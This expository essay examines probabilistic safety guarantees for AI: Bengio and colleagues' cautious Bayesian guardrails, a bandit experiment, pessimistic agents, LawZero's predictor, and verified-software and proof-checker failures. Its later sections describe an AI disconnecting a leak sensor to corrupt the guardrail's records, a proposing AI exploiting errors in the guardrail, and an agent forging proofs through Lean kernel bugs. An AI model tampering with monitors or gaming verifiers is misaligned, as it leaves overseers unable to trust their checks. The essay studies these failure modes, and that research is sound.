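After some number N of observations, the true theory is therefore more probable than any rival. Proposition 3.3 uses this fact. It selects a theory $\tilde{\tau}$ that is both plausible and alarming, by maximising the posterior times the probability of harm:

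$$p_t(\tilde{\tau}) \, h_t(\tilde{\tau}, x) = \max_{\tau} \; p_t(\tau) \, h_t(\tau, x)$$

From observation N onwards, the selected theory gives harm at least its true probability:

$$h_t(\tau^*, x) \leq h_t(\tilde{\tau}, x)$$

In the proof, the true theory is one of the candidates. Each candidate's probability is multiplied by the probability of harm under it, so a less probable theory can have an equal or larger product than the true theory only if harm is more probable under it.

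For the tank, the products are 0.0009 for a sound wall, 0.004 for a worn one and 0.012 for a cracked one, so the bound is the cracked wall's risk, 0.6. But nobody knows N. Suppose the wall is cracked, but misleading early readings have lowered the posterior probability of a crack to 0.005. The cracked wall's product is then 0.003, less than the worn wall's, so the guardrail selects the worn wall and reports a risk of 0.05 when the true risk is 0.6. More readings would eventually correct the error, but the tank might burst first. The guarantee is therefore asymptotic, a kind that Dalrymple and colleagues rank below sound bounds.

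### Observations that depend on one another

An AI's actions affect what it observes next, and people change their behaviour in response to it, so its observations are not independent. The posterior probability of the true theory then need not approach 1, because a false theory may make the same predictions as the true one from some point onwards. Bengio and colleagues prove instead that this probability is unlikely ever to fall very low.

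Let i* be the true theory's number in the list and P(i*) its prior. The proof follows the quantity

$$W_t = \frac{1}{p_t(\tau^*)}$$

which grows as the true theory loses credibility. Lemma 4.1 establishes that W is a supermartingale, like the score for the pressure vessel, so on average it does not increase from one observation to the next. Suppose, for example, that a coin is fair and that the only rival theory gives heads a probability of 0.9. Both theories have a prior of 0.5, so W starts at 2. If the coin lands heads, the posterior of the true theory falls to 0.357 and W rises to 2.8. If it lands tails, the posterior rises to 0.833 and W falls to 1.2. The two results are equally likely, so the average is still 2.

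Ville's inequality, the theorem behind the pressure-vessel bound, implies that W has a probability of at most δ of ever reaching 1/δ times its starting value. So, with probability at least 1 − δ, the posterior of the true theory never falls below δP(i*). Bengio and colleagues also show that no better general limit exists. In their example, the true theory gives the first observation a probability of only δ, while a rival theory gives it a probability of 1. The two theories make the same predictions afterwards, so no later evidence can restore the true theory's lost probability.

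The guardrail can now drop improbable theories with little danger of dropping the true one. It ranks the theories from most to least probable and keeps a theory if its posterior is at least a fraction α of the combined posterior of that theory and all those ranked above it. If τ₁, τ₂ and so on are the theories in that order, the set it keeps after t observations is

$$S_t = \Big\{ \tau_n : p_t(\tau_n) \geq \alpha \, \big[ p_t(\tau_1) + \dots + p_t(\tau_n) \big] \Big\}$$

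Proposition 4.5 is the main result. If α < δP(i*), then with probability at least 1 − δ, the following holds at every step t and for every situation and action x:

$$h_t(\tau^*, x) \leq \max_{\tau \in S_t} h_t(\tau, x)$$

The left-hand side is the true probability of harm at step t, and the right-hand side is the highest probability of harm under any theory in the set. The condition on α is meant to keep the true theory in the set. The combined posterior in the ranking never exceeds 1, so the set includes every theory with a posterior of at least α. If α is below δP(i*), the true theory can drop out of the set only if its posterior falls below δP(i*), and the probability that this ever happens is at most δ.

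A single δ covers every action the guardrail checks over the life of the system. The bound is also valid from the first observation, so engineers don't have to wait for an unknown N. Early on, the bound may be so high that the guardrail blocks nearly everything.

### How much caution a small δ requires

A smaller α keeps more theories in the set, which makes the guardrail more cautious. With α = 0.05, the worn-wall theory stays in because 0.08 is more than 0.05 × 0.98, but the cracked-wall theory drops out because 0.02 is less than 0.05. With α = 0.01, all three theories remain.

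| Method | Estimated risk | Decision if the limit is 0.02 |
|---|---|---|
| Average over theories | 0.0169 | Allow |
| Cautious bound, α = 0.05 | 0.05 | Block |
| Cautious bound, α = 0.01 | 0.6 | Block |

Suppose the true theory had a prior of 0.2 and the engineers choose δ = 0.1. Then α must be below 0.02, so the theorem covers α = 0.01 but not α = 0.05. Both values of α block the plan here, but if the limit were 0.1, the guardrail would allow the plan at α = 0.05. If the wall is cracked, the guardrail would then understate the risk by a factor of 12.

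A 10 per cent chance of losing the true theory is far too high if the harm is a catastrophe. If the guardrail allows n actions, each with an estimated risk of at most C, the theorem limits the total probability of harm to δ + nC, so δ has to be tiny too. With δ = 10⁻⁶ and the same prior of 0.2, α has to be below 2 × 10⁻⁷.

At that setting, a theory with a posterior of one in a million belongs to the set, and if it implies that the tank will certainly burst, the bound is 1. The set may also be very large. If the leading theory has a posterior of 0.9, the set can hold at most 11 theories at α = 0.01, but about 527,000 when α is just under 2 × 10⁻⁷. At least one of them would probably predict disaster from any given action. The guardrail would then block almost every action, including those that prevent accidents.

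More data may not fix this. Bengio and colleagues point out that some simple theories fit any amount of data and still treat harmless actions as harmful. For example, the theory that the tank will burst the first time its pressure exceeds the old maximum fits any record of safe operation. If engineers restarted the calculation after a trial period, with the posteriors as the new priors, the true theory might start with a prior near 1. That would relax the limit only about fivefold, because α would still have to be below δ.

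The engineers also can't look up P(i*), because they don't know which theory is true. They have to assume a lower limit, which may be extremely small. A common choice of prior halves the probability of a theory for every extra bit in its description. A true theory that takes 1,000 bits to write down, or about 125 characters of text, would then have a prior of roughly 10⁻³⁰¹.

Proposition 4.3 gives a simpler bound that doesn't use the cautious set. It divides the largest product of posterior and harm probability by δP(i*). For the tank with δ = 0.1, this gives 0.012 / 0.02 = 0.6, the same bound as the cautious set gives. With δ = 10⁻⁶ it gives 60,000, which is uninformative because a probability can't exceed 1.

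### The exploding bandit

Bengio and colleagues tested their guardrails on a *bandit*, a simulated slot machine with several arms, in this case 10. The agent can see which of ten features each arm has. An arm's average reward is the number of its features that appear on a hidden list, and the machine adds random noise to each reward. The agent starts by treating all 1,024 possible lists as equally likely and updates their probabilities after every reward. It chooses arms partly at random, favoring those with a high expected reward.

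If a reward exceeds a threshold, the bandit explodes and the episode ends. Otherwise the episode lasts up to 25 steps. The threshold is roughly the average reward expected from the best arm, so the most profitable arms are also the most dangerous. This imitates a company whose profits conflict with safety. The guardrail blocks any arm whose estimated probability of an explosion exceeds a limit C, and if it blocks all ten, the episode ends.

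The researchers averaged deaths and rewards over 10,000 episodes for four kinds of guardrail. One of them "cheats" by using the hidden list.

| Guardrail | Deaths | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Cheating: true probability of harm | Near zero at low C, high at C = 0.1 | Generally higher than with the average |
| Average over theories | Zero at low C, frequent at higher C | Generally lower than with the cheating guardrail |
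| Proposition 4.5, α near 0 | Low, even at higher C | Low, because it forbids almost everything |
| Proposition 4.5, α near 1 | Frequent | Higher up to a point, then lower at C = 0.1 because of early deaths |
| Proposition 3.3 | Low | Low, much as with α near 0 |

At C = 0.1, a loose limit on the risk of each action, the agent died often even under the cheating guardrail, which uses the true model of the world. If every action carried a 10 per cent risk of death, an agent would have about a 93 per cent chance of dying within 25 steps.

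With α in the middle of its range, the guardrail based on Proposition 4.5 performed much like the average. Sometimes it had more deaths and less reward, and sometimes it had fewer deaths and more reward. The experiment confirms that α controls how cautious the guardrail is, but it does not show that the cautious bound trades reward for safety better than the average does.

In a separate run, the researchers switched off the explosions and the guardrail and had an agent choose arms at random. They counted how often the cautious estimate was at least as high as the true probability of harm. Proposition 4.5 guarantees a frequency of at least 1 − α/P(i*). Each list has a prior of about 0.001, so this lower bound is above zero only when α is below about 0.001, and it reaches 90 per cent only when α is about 0.0001 or less. At larger values of α, the estimate was still high enough far more often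 than the proposition guarantees.

The guardrail's good overall record came from the less dangerous actions. For actions with a true harm probability of 0.5, it usually underestimated the danger when α was large. A regulator who saw only the overall frequency would miss these cases, in which the guardrail was most needed.

### What the theorem takes for granted

The main assumption is that the true theory is in the set and has a prior above 0. Bengio and colleagues illustrate why this is needed with a fair coin and two theories that give heads probabilities such as 0.6 and 0.4, which are wrong by the same amount in opposite directions. As the tosses continue, the lead switches between the theories infinitely many times, and each theory's posterior repeatedly comes arbitrarily close to 1. In the tank example, if nobody had thought of a crack, the bound would be 0.05 at either setting of α,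 and nothing in the calculation would reveal that a theory was missing.

The guardrail also needs correct posteriors. In the bandit, a computer can work through all 1,024 theories, but realistic theories are too numerous and too large for this. Bengio and colleagues suggest training a neural network to estimate the posteriors. They warn that approximating the cautious set is much harder than approximating the posteriors alone, and that the AI proposing the actions might learn to exploit errors in the network. Bengio still sees an advantage in this approach, because more computing power can bring the estimates closer to the true posteriors without new data, so the same computing power that makes AI more dangerous could also improve the guardrail.

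The theorem treats harm as a yes-or-no variable whose probability can be calculated under every theory, but it doesn't include a way to define harm. This omission is particularly awkward when the AI can interfere with the records the guardrail learns from.

Suppose that the chemical plant has a sensor that records leaks. Under one theory, harm means that gas has leaked, and under another, it means that the sensor has recorded a leak. The theories agree about everything else, so they make the same predictions as long as the sensor works. The ratio of their posteriors then stays equal to the ratio of their priors, however much data is collected. If the AI disconnects the sensor and gas escapes, the record shows no leak, which counts as evidence for the second, wrong theory.

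The cautious set offers some protection. Bengio and colleagues show that if α is small enough, the set will probably contain both theories as long as the records have been accurate. If tampering also counts as harm under the correct theory, the guardrail will block the first attempt to disconnect the sensor. The protection depends on blocking that attempt, because false records may later remove the correct theory from the set. It also fails if α is too large, or if nobody included a theory on which tampering is harmful.

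### Does the bound assume what it is meant to prove?

*A Safety Guarantee and Its Boundary*, a note submitted to the forum LessWrong, argues that the main assumption makes the guarantee circular. To apply the theorem, engineers would have to verify that their set of theories includes one that is correct in every respect relevant to harm. The note argues that for an AI working in open-ended domains, this amounts to verifying that the AI's world model is adequate, which is the problem the bound was supposed to solve. If the assumption fails, no weaker guarantee remains. LessWrong's automated filter rejected the note under the site's ban on text written with language models, but the argument is worth testing.

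Bengio and colleagues state openly that their bound requires the true theory to be in the set of theories considered. Only one of the six open problems they end with bears directly on this condition. They hope to derive bounds from partial explanations, like the cautious stories people tell themselves about what could go wrong, so that no single theory would have to describe everything correctly. Another problem is how to turn an ordinary-language description of harm into a variable with probabilities. The other four are excessive caution, the computation needed for posteriors, the search for a cautious theory and approximation errors. Solving those four would not add a missing theory to the set.

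The charge of circularity goes too far, however, because we can know that a set contains the true theory without knowing which one it is. Someone who has forgotten a three-digit code can be certain that it is one of a thousand. A broad enough set of theories could give similar confidence. Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, consider a class that includes essentially every probabilistic model a computer could run, and they regard the assumption that it contains the truth as innocuous. The bound is correct even if every theory in the set is false, as long as one of them gives the action at least its true probability of harm. But the theorem does not ensure that such a theory will stay in the set if the true one is absent.

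However, a very broad class may give the true theory a tiny prior, and α must then be set so low that the guardrail blocks nearly everything. No computer can calculate the posteriors for such a class either. A narrow class makes the calculation feasible, but the engineers then need some other reason to believe that the class contains the true theory. The theorem itself is not circular, but the charge of circularity is fair against any guardrail small enough to build today.

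### Pessimistic agents

Cohen and Hutter had earlier applied similar reasoning to an agent that acts for itself. The agent collects its most probable world models until they cover a fraction β of the posterior. It then chooses the policy that earns the most reward under the worst of these models. It also has a mentor, either a person or a program known to be safe. The agent lets the mentor choose the action if the mentor seems likely to do much better, or if every policy might earn nothing in the worst case.

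Their main safety result concerns any event E that has never happened. Let μ be the true world model, w(μ) its prior and c_E a constant that depends on E. The probability that the agent never causes E for the first time by an action of its own is at least

$$1 - \frac{1 - \beta}{c_E \, w(\mu)}$$

The proof uses a second world model that is identical to the true one until E happens, after which all rewards are 0 forever. Both models make the same predictions until E happens, so the second model's posterior remains a fixed fraction c_E of the true model's. If β is close enough to 1, the agent always takes the second model into account. Under that model, causing E earns no reward, so the agent chooses a different action or asks the mentor.

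Nobody has to describe E or recognise it when it happens, as long as a computer could in principle detect it within certain limits on time and memory. This is useful for irreversible harm, because the agent avoids the first occurrence without having seen an example. But the agent must again be extremely pessimistic. If w(μ) = 0.2 and c_E = 0.01, keeping the probability of failure below 10⁻⁶ requires the agent to consider world models that cover all but two billionths of the posterior.

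The agent has no definition of "bad", so it avoids good surprises as well as bad ones. The mentor partly makes up for this. Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent's policy eventually becomes at least as good as the mentor's, and that the probability of asking for help approaches 0. The agent can even outperform the mentor. If the mentor tosses a coin to choose between two familiar actions, one of which gives twice the reward, the agent learns to prefer that one. Bengio and colleagues suggest using a mentor to correct their own guardrail's excessive caution. Safety then depends on the mentor never causing the catastrophe, and Cohen and Hutter have a practical algorithm only for very simple classes of models.

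### LawZero's later work

Bengio has since continued this research at LawZero, a nonprofit in Montréal. *Introducing LawZero* describes the nonprofit's aim as building an AI without goals or memory that estimates the probability that statements are true. One use would be to estimate how likely an action proposed by another AI is to cause harm.

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) sets out the theory behind this "Scientist AI". Its training data distinguish "someone claimed that X" from "X is true", so the predictor learns to explain what people write instead of imitating it. Designers can describe the harm in ordinary language, and the predictor can spread its probability over several interpretations of that description. This is progress on one of the open problems from 2024, but the designers still have to decide which harms to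 describe.

The guardrail in this design withholds an answer if releasing it would raise the log-odds of harm by a set amount compared with saying nothing. For a probability p, the log-odds are ln(p/(1 − p)). A permitted rise of 0.1 allows a risk of 10⁻⁶ to grow to about 1.1 × 10⁻⁶, but also a risk of 20 per cent to grow to 21.6 per cent. Because small rises add up, Bengio and colleagues must also assume that the guardrail would keep the total increase acceptable over a whole deployment even if the predictor were perfect.

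The new guardrail averages over theories, whereas the 2024 bound uses the most alarming plausible theory. For the tank, a perfect predictor of this kind would report 0.0169 rather than 0.6. Engineers can add caution by choosing a low threshold, but they no longer have the theorem that limits the risk under the true theory. The 2026 paper measures safety relative to the posterior, and leaves open whether the data are good enough for the posterior to reflect the relevant dangers. It still requires the class of models to contain a correct one, and defends this assumption on the grounds that language and computer code can express every known scientific model.

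The paper's main theorem limits the probability that training produces a dangerous predictor:

$$\Pr(\text{dangerous predictor at training step } t) \leq C_{\text{bad}} \times R_{\text{shell}}$$

Bengio and colleagues group randomly initialised predictors by how well they score on the training objective, and define R_shell as the largest fraction of dangerous predictors in any group. C_bad is the largest factor by which training can increase that fraction. They expect both to be small because training never rewards the predictor for the effects of its answers, and because serious harm would require many coordinated errors. For example, they imagine a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot that would cause serious harm only if it misjudged 100 critical messages for each of 100 users. If 1 per cent of predictors made each error, and the errors were independent, the fraction that made all 10,000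 would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰.

The theorem does not assume that the errors are independent, because one mistaken belief about which messages are harmful could cause all 10,000 at once. The fraction might then be close to 1 per cent. Neither R_shell nor C_bad can be computed directly in practice, and the bound so far has no numerical value. Researchers can refute a claim that dangerous predictors are rare by searching for them, but a search that finds none doesn't establish the claim.

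LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) presents the argument as a formal case that rests on assumptions, not an absolute guarantee. The argument covers the danger that the predictor develops hidden goals, but not deliberate misuse or one-off honest mistakes. Excluding isolated mistakes matters little if a catastrophe would require thousands of coordinated errors. But a guardrail's single misjudgment of a pathogen recipe may be an honest mistake, and the theorem does not limit how often such mistakes happen.

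## What a guarantee is worth when its assumptions may be false

All the bounds described so far hold only if certain assumptions are true, so anyone deciding whether to trust a bound also needs to know how likely those assumptions are to fail. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, worked out what this does to very small probabilities. Let X mean that a catastrophe occurs, and A that the argument for the bound is sound. A report that puts the risk at one in a billion has calculated P(X | A), the probability of the catastrophe if the argument is sound. The public needs to know P(X), which is

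$$P(X) = P(A)\,P(X \mid A) + P(\neg A)\,P(X \mid \neg A)$$

where ¬A means that the argument has a flaw.

Suppose that one argument of this quality in a thousand is flawed, and that the catastrophe has a probability of 1 per cent if the argument is flawed. Then

$$P(X) = 0.999 \times 10^{-9} + 10^{-3} \times 10^{-2} \approx 10^{-5}$$

This is ten thousand times the reported figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility of a flaw. Even if a better calculation lowered the reported figure to 10⁻¹², the answer would still be about 10⁻⁵. Ord and colleagues use a probability of one in a thousand instead of 1 per cent in their own example, and arrive at 10⁻⁶.

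A flawed argument can overstate a risk as well as understate it, but these errors don't cancel out when the reported risk is tiny. A reported risk of one in a billion can be too high by at most one in a billion, but it can be too low by much more. Ord and colleagues also apply the reasoning to their own paper. If there is a 90 per cent chance that they are wrong and that people should take such reports at face value, the probability in their example is 0.9 × 10⁻⁹ + 0.1 × 10⁻⁶, or about 10⁻⁷, still a hundred times the reported figure.

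### How often careful arguments fail

The retraction rate gives a rough lower limit for P(¬A), since journals retract only papers whose flaws are serious and come to light. Ord and colleagues cite a study of biomedical papers in which about 6 in 100,000 were retracted. The study estimated that the rate would be between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Hospital staff get about 1 to 2 per cent of drug doses wrong, although lives depend on them. Ord and colleagues think risk analysts are probably more careful, but not by many orders of magnitude, and suggest a one-in-a-thousand chance of a mistake in each simple calculation.

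An argument can fail in its theory, its model or its calculations. If T, M and C mean that these are adequate, and calculation errors are independent of the rest, then

$$P(A) = P(T)\,P(M \mid T)\,P(C)$$

Lord Kelvin's estimate that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old was wrong because of a flaw in his theory. Nobody yet knew that radioactivity heats the planet. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test had an adequate theory but left the reactions of lithium-7 out of their model. The bomb released 15 megatons instead of the predicted 4 to 8, and the fallout killed a Japanese fisherman. A machine-checked proof mainly improves P(C), the probability that the calculation is correct. It would have confirmed that the Castle Bravo calculation followed from the model, but not that the model included every relevant reaction.

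Before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider opened near New York, physicists calculated that the probability of its producing a form of matter that could destroy the Earth was below 2 × 10⁻⁹ per year. The calculation had about 30 steps. If each step had a one-in-ten-thousand chance of containing an error, the chance of at least one error was about 0.3 per cent, more than a million times the calculated bound.

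The argument relied partly on the fact that the Earth and the Moon have survived billions of years of similar collisions with cosmic rays. In 2005, Tegmark, who later proposed provably safe AI, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom pointed out that this reasoning was flawed because nobody could have observed the Earth's destruction, which makes its survival weaker evidence than it seems. They corrected for this and obtained a bound of 10⁻¹² per year. By then, the collider had been running for five years on the basis of the flawed report.

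*Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (Johnson 2017) describes how the safety argument for the Large Hadron Collider at CERN, the European physics laboratory, changed several times. In 1999 physicists said that no collider in the foreseeable future could make a black hole. In 2001 two teams showed that this one might. CERN then argued that such black holes would evaporate at once, but in 2004 a pioneer of the theory of evaporation questioned this. A new paper in 2008 therefore combined several arguments. If black holes did not evaporate, they would probably keep their electric charge, and then the ones made by cosmic rays would already have shown whether they are dangerous. If they neither evaporated nor kept their charge, either they would grow too slowly to matter, or the ones made by cosmic rays would already have destroyed stars that astronomers can still see.

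Ord and colleagues praise this structure because each argument covers some of the cases in which the previous one fails. It helps less if the same people make the same mistake in every argument. Johnson notes that all five members of CERN's safety group came from its own theory division. In the collider's engineering, four reviews missed the same error, a magnet design that neglected a simple balance of forces. The magnet broke in a 2007 test.

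### The risk if the argument is wrong

P(X | ¬A) is the hardest number to estimate, because the report's calculations don't apply if A is false. Ord and colleagues calculate that if society would accept 1,000 expected deaths from the Large Hadron Collider, and the safety argument has a one-in-ten-thousand chance of being flawed, the risk is acceptable only if P(X | ¬A) is below 0.15 per cent. They don't claim that it is higher, only that nobody had offered a substantial reason to think it was lower.

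Suppose 99 per cent of flaws are slips that leave the true risk below one in a million, and the other 1 per cent are omissions of a mechanism that makes the catastrophe certain. P(X | ¬A) is then about 1 per cent, almost all of it from the omissions. The estimate therefore depends on how often experts in the field overlook something decisive. Historical cases allow only a rough estimate of that frequency.

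Most flaws in a collider safety report are probably harmless, since nobody had strong reasons to expect a disaster anyway. An error in an AI verifier's world model is worse, because developers use the verifier on an AI they consider dangerous without it, and little else may be left to prevent harm. Unlike a proton beam, the AI also searches for plans that the verifier will accept, and this search can lead it to exactly those plans whose danger the world model fails to represent.

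Developers can lower P(X | ¬A) by limiting what the system controls. An AI that only sets the timing of a town's traffic lights could cause crashes but not the end of civilization, even if the argument for its safety is completely mistaken. The claim that its limited control prevents a catastrophe is a second argument with its own assumptions, such as that the AI can't break into other computers. But this second argument doesn't depend on the details of the traffic model, so an error in that model wouldn't undermine it.

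### "Impossible" is also conditional

For a worst-case guarantee, P(X | A) is 0. With the other numbers as before, P(X) is 10⁻² × 10⁻³ = 10⁻⁵, which is within about 0.01 per cent of the risk under the one-in-a-billion bound. Replacing a very small bound with a proof of impossibility therefore makes almost no difference to the risk unless the proof also rests on better assumptions.

A proof can sometimes avoid an assumption that a probability bound would need. For example, a proof that covers every order in which messages can arrive doesn't need an estimate of how often they arrive out of order, and such an estimate could be wrong. But a proof may also leave out chance events that a probability model would include. Studies of verified software provide some evidence of how far the assumptions hold in practice.

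*An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) reports 16 bugs found in more than eight months of searching three verified systems that keep data consistent across several computers. Eleven were in the *shim layer*, the unverified code that connects the verified part to the network and the disk, three were in the verification tools and two were in specifications. One system, Chapar, used a network protocol that may lose or duplicate messages, although its algorithms assumed a reliable network. A duplicated message could make an old value overwrite a newer one, so that a user saw the reply to a request but not the request. A bug in another system's verification tools could make them accept incorrect programs as verified.

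Fonseca and colleagues found no bugs in the verified protocols, whereas mature unverified systems have many protocol bugs. The compiler CompCert, which translates C programs into machine instructions, has a similar record. According to *The Trusted Computing Base of the CompCert Verified Compiler* (2022), none of the known problems were in its verified parts, and most were in the final stage, which expands and prints the instructions. A more recent article on kirancodes.me, *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, describes 105 million fuzzing runs on a verified compression library, which exposed no memory errors in the library's own code. The runs did expose a memory error in the software that runs all programs written in the language Lean, and a crash in a file parser that nobody had verified.

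Specifications and proofs can be wrong too. *Verification Theatre* (Kobeissi, 2026) lists 13 vulnerabilities in two cryptographic libraries with verified parts. Nine were in unverified code, including a byte-order mistake that caused decryption failures in the messaging app Signal. The other four were in the verified specifications and proofs, including a wrong constant and a false proof about how the software stores data. The libraries' maintainer replied to the early findings in February, before the final version of Kobeissi's paper in June. That reply, *The strengths and limits of formal verification* (Bhargavan, 2026), states that nobody had yet found a bug in the verified code. It also reports that an older library, HACL*, needed its specifications corrected twice in nine years.

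A hardware fault can defeat a proof's guarantee even if the software has no errors. In an attack called Rowhammer, a program reads the same rows of a memory chip so often that electrical disturbance flips bits in neighbouring rows. In 2015 Google researchers used this to give an ordinary program full control of a Linux computer. A proof about the operating system normally assumes that memory keeps what the processor has stored in it, so the proof can be correct while the attack succeeds. Even perfect digital parts may remove only a fraction of the danger in a larger system. Critics of guaranteed safe AI cite an analysis that attributes about 20 per cent of the failure risk of Mars missions to software, and verified code can't address the rest.

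These studies suggest that one in a thousand is far too low a value for P(¬A) when the claim is that a whole verified system works as intended. All three systems that Fonseca and colleagues examined had flaws. But the systems were research prototypes, and the flaws usually caused a server crash or a wrong answer. The figures show how often the assumptions fail, and are only weak evidence of how often such a failure would end in catastrophe.

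### Proof checkers under attack

Errors in proofs written by hand can survive for years. *Formal Verification of a Distributed Dynamic Reconfiguration Protocol* (2021) mentions EPaxos, a method for keeping several computers in agreement. Its inventors published it with a safety proof, but researchers found a safety bug several years later. Machine checking is meant to catch such errors, and the plan to let an untrusted AI write the proofs depends on that checking.

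Events in 2026 weakened that argument. On 25 July Ramana Kumar published a forged disproof of the Collatz conjecture, a statement about whole numbers. The *kernel* of Lean, the core program that checks every proof, accepted it. *Lean 4 kernel soundness bug* (Brossard, 2026) reports that the disproof also passed an independent checker, nanoda, and that Lean listed it as using no axioms. Anyone who exploited the kernel bug could have "proved" any statement, including that an unsafe system was safe. Lean released a correction three days later. According to the release notes (Lean, 2026), nanoda had a separate, unrelated bug, which Kumar had exploited at the same time.

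In its notes for 21 August, Lean (2026) describes a kernel bug that an OpenAI researcher found with the company's internal models. An OpenAI agent then used the bug to produce two different false proofs. Nanoda rejected both, but it accepted a false proof based on another bug. In September, Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) presented a nonsensical proof that worked because Lean's compiled code and its logical definitions gave different results for an operation on text. The kernel was not at fault, and Lean's list of the proof's axioms showed that the proof relied on the compiler.

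Bugs of this kind are a small danger to honest users, who are unlikely, according to the study of CompCert, to stumble on an error in a proof checker without noticing that something is wrong. But if developers train an AI to produce proofs that a checker accepts, the training rewards a forged proof as much as a real one. Lean's creator, Leo de Moura, expects more such cases because "AIs are really good at exploiting soundness bugs in the kernels". In the Collatz case, open publication let another programmer find the bug within three days, but a gatekeeper that acts on a proof within seconds would not have that protection.

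### Models that allow more than the world does

A *sound over-approximation* is a model that allows everything the real system can do, and possibly more. If R is the set of behaviours possible in reality and M the set that the model allows, then

$$R \subseteq M \quad \Rightarrow \quad \sup_{r \in R} \Pr\nolimits_r(\text{harm}) \leq \sup_{m \in M} \Pr\nolimits_m(\text{harm})$$

The highest risk in the model is then at least as high as the highest risk in reality. The model can be vague, as long as it doesn't rule out anything that could happen. For example, a model whose only assumption is that a part stays below 50 degrees is enough to prove that the part won't melt if its melting point is 80 degrees.

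Over-approximation could have prevented some of the bugs that Fonseca and colleagues found. If the model of Chapar's network had allowed messages to be lost or duplicated, the developers could not have completed their proof until the program handled both. Over-approximation corrects false precision, but someone still has to show that R lies inside M. Wide margins around every quantity in the Castle Bravo model would not have added the reaction it left out.

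Critics and supporters of guaranteed safe AI disagree about whether such models are feasible for biology. The critics argue that to predict whether a new virus is harmful, a verifier would have to simulate its effects on a human body over years. A leading simulation in 2022 covered 20 minutes in the life of one artificially simplified cell, while a human body has about 36 trillion cells. Getting the measurements for such a simulation would also be hard. A recent map of one cubic millimetre of brain tissue, about a millionth of the whole brain, took up 1.4 petabytes and still contained errors that people had to correct by hand.

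Supporters reply that showing something is safe doesn't require exact predictions, such as how often a patient will cough. To show that a virus can't infect people, it would be enough to compare each of its proteins with each protein on the surface of human cells and show that no pair could let the virus in. Each comparison involves a patch of membrane about 100 nanometres in radius. Because the test over-approximates the danger, it would also reject some useful gene therapies.

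The reply refutes the claim that a verifier must simulate a whole body. But the simpler test assumes that entry through one of these pairs is the only route to harm. The critics mention that someone could insert a harmful sequence directly into human DNA. A virus could also cause a famine by attacking crops. Verifiers could add a test for each route, but the guarantee would cover only the routes they listed. Verifiers would also have to show that their model of two proteins never misses a dangerous match.

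Supporters would allow some sequences that fail the test if an antibody could neutralise the dangerous protein. Safety would then depend on making that antibody, detecting an outbreak and delivering treatment in time. Guaranteeing safety would therefore require modelling human organizations and behaviour, which the test on proteins had avoided.

### Many distributions instead of one

Reporting the highest risk under a set of distributions removes the need to choose a single probability, and can also remove an assumption of independence. Suppose each of two proof checkers has a one-in-a-thousand chance of accepting a certain forged proof. If their errors are independent, both accept it with probability 10⁻⁶. If the set includes every possible relation between their errors, the highest probability that both accept it is 10⁻³, since both may fail on the same proofs. Kumar's forgery supports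 using the larger figure, because it was designed to exploit a different bug in each checker.

An analyst who doubts the whole model can go further. Let p be the probability of harm according to the model, and suppose that with weight η some other distribution Q is correct, about which nothing is known. The highest risk is

$$\sup_{Q}\,\big[(1-\eta)\,p + \eta\,Q(\text{harm})\big] = (1-\eta)\,p + \eta$$

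This is the equation of Ord and colleagues with P(X | ¬A) set to 1. For p = 10⁻⁹ and η = 10⁻³, the bound is about 10⁻³. Setting P(X | ¬A) to 1 allows for the worst case when its value is unknown, but the resulting bound is probably too high to justify any action that could cause a catastrophe. To get a lower figure, the analyst has to exclude some distributions, and the bound is then guaranteed only if the true distribution is not one of them. The Bayesian bounds make this kind of assumption when they assume that the true theory has a positive prior.

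### Watching for errors

*Runtime monitoring* deals with wrong assumptions after deployment, with a backup controller ready to take over. Supporters cite Google DeepMind's table-tennis robot, which learned in a simulation that represented the bat's soft rubber with three extra springs. Nobody proved how accurate this was, but it was good enough for the robot to beat most human players, and a monitor could detect balls that didn't bounce as expected.

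Suppose that when the model is dangerously wrong, the monitor detects the error in time in 99 per cent of cases, and the backup then works in 99 per cent of those. Together they prevent about 98 per cent of catastrophes, which reduces the risk of 10⁻⁵ calculated earlier to about 2 × 10⁻⁷. This is still 200 times the stated bound of 10⁻⁹.

A guarantee holds only while its model is correct, so monitoring is still useful, though some critics think a real guarantee would make it pointless. Monitoring works only if there is some warning before the failure. If a wrong model makes the same predictions as the right one until the moment of disaster, as with a hidden crack that gives way all at once, there is nothing to detect beforehand. Backups can also have faults that stay hidden because they rarely run. Three of the eleven shim-layer bugs in the study by Fonseca and colleagues were in code meant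 to restore a server after a crash.

### A discount for each step

The proposal for guaranteed safe AI includes a simple way of allowing for a doubtful model. Suppose a plan lasts n steps, and at each step the model has a probability of at most ε of being wrong, given that it has been right until then. The probability that it is right throughout is at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. If a proof shows that the plan is safe according to the model, the plan is safe in reality with at least this probability. If the proof gives only a bound p on the risk, then

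$$P(\text{harm}) \leq 1 - (1-\varepsilon)^n + p$$

With ε = 10⁻⁶ and 10,000 steps, the first part of the bound comes to about 1 per cent, so reducing p from 10⁻⁹ to 0 would make no practical difference. Keeping the total near one in a million would require an ε of about 10⁻¹⁰.

The formula shows how the guarantee weakens as a plan gets longer, and it is cautious because it counts every error in the model as a catastrophe. It can be too cautious if errors are permanent. Suppose there is a one in a thousand chance that a model lacks an important mechanism, and that if it lacks nothing, it is correct at every step. The model then has a 99.9 per cent chance of being right over any number of steps, but the discount with ε = 10⁻³ gives only 37 per cent for 1,000 steps.

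The formula doesn't show how to find ε. Engineers might estimate it from a period of normal operation, but a powerful AI may take the system into conditions nobody has observed, where the model is wrong more often. An ε valid in familiar conditions would then give a discount that is much too small.

### Whether stated assumptions are safer

Supporters of guaranteed safe AI argue that every safety strategy relies on beliefs about the world, and that theirs merely makes those beliefs explicit. Testing a chatbot, for example, assumes that its future users will resemble the testers. This is a good answer to anyone who rejects a guarantee just because it has assumptions. Explicit assumptions also have practical value. Fonseca and colleagues, for example, found that the bugs were concentrated in interface components that usually had only a few hundred lines of code. They built a tool to test those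 components that automatically detects 13 of the 16 bugs.

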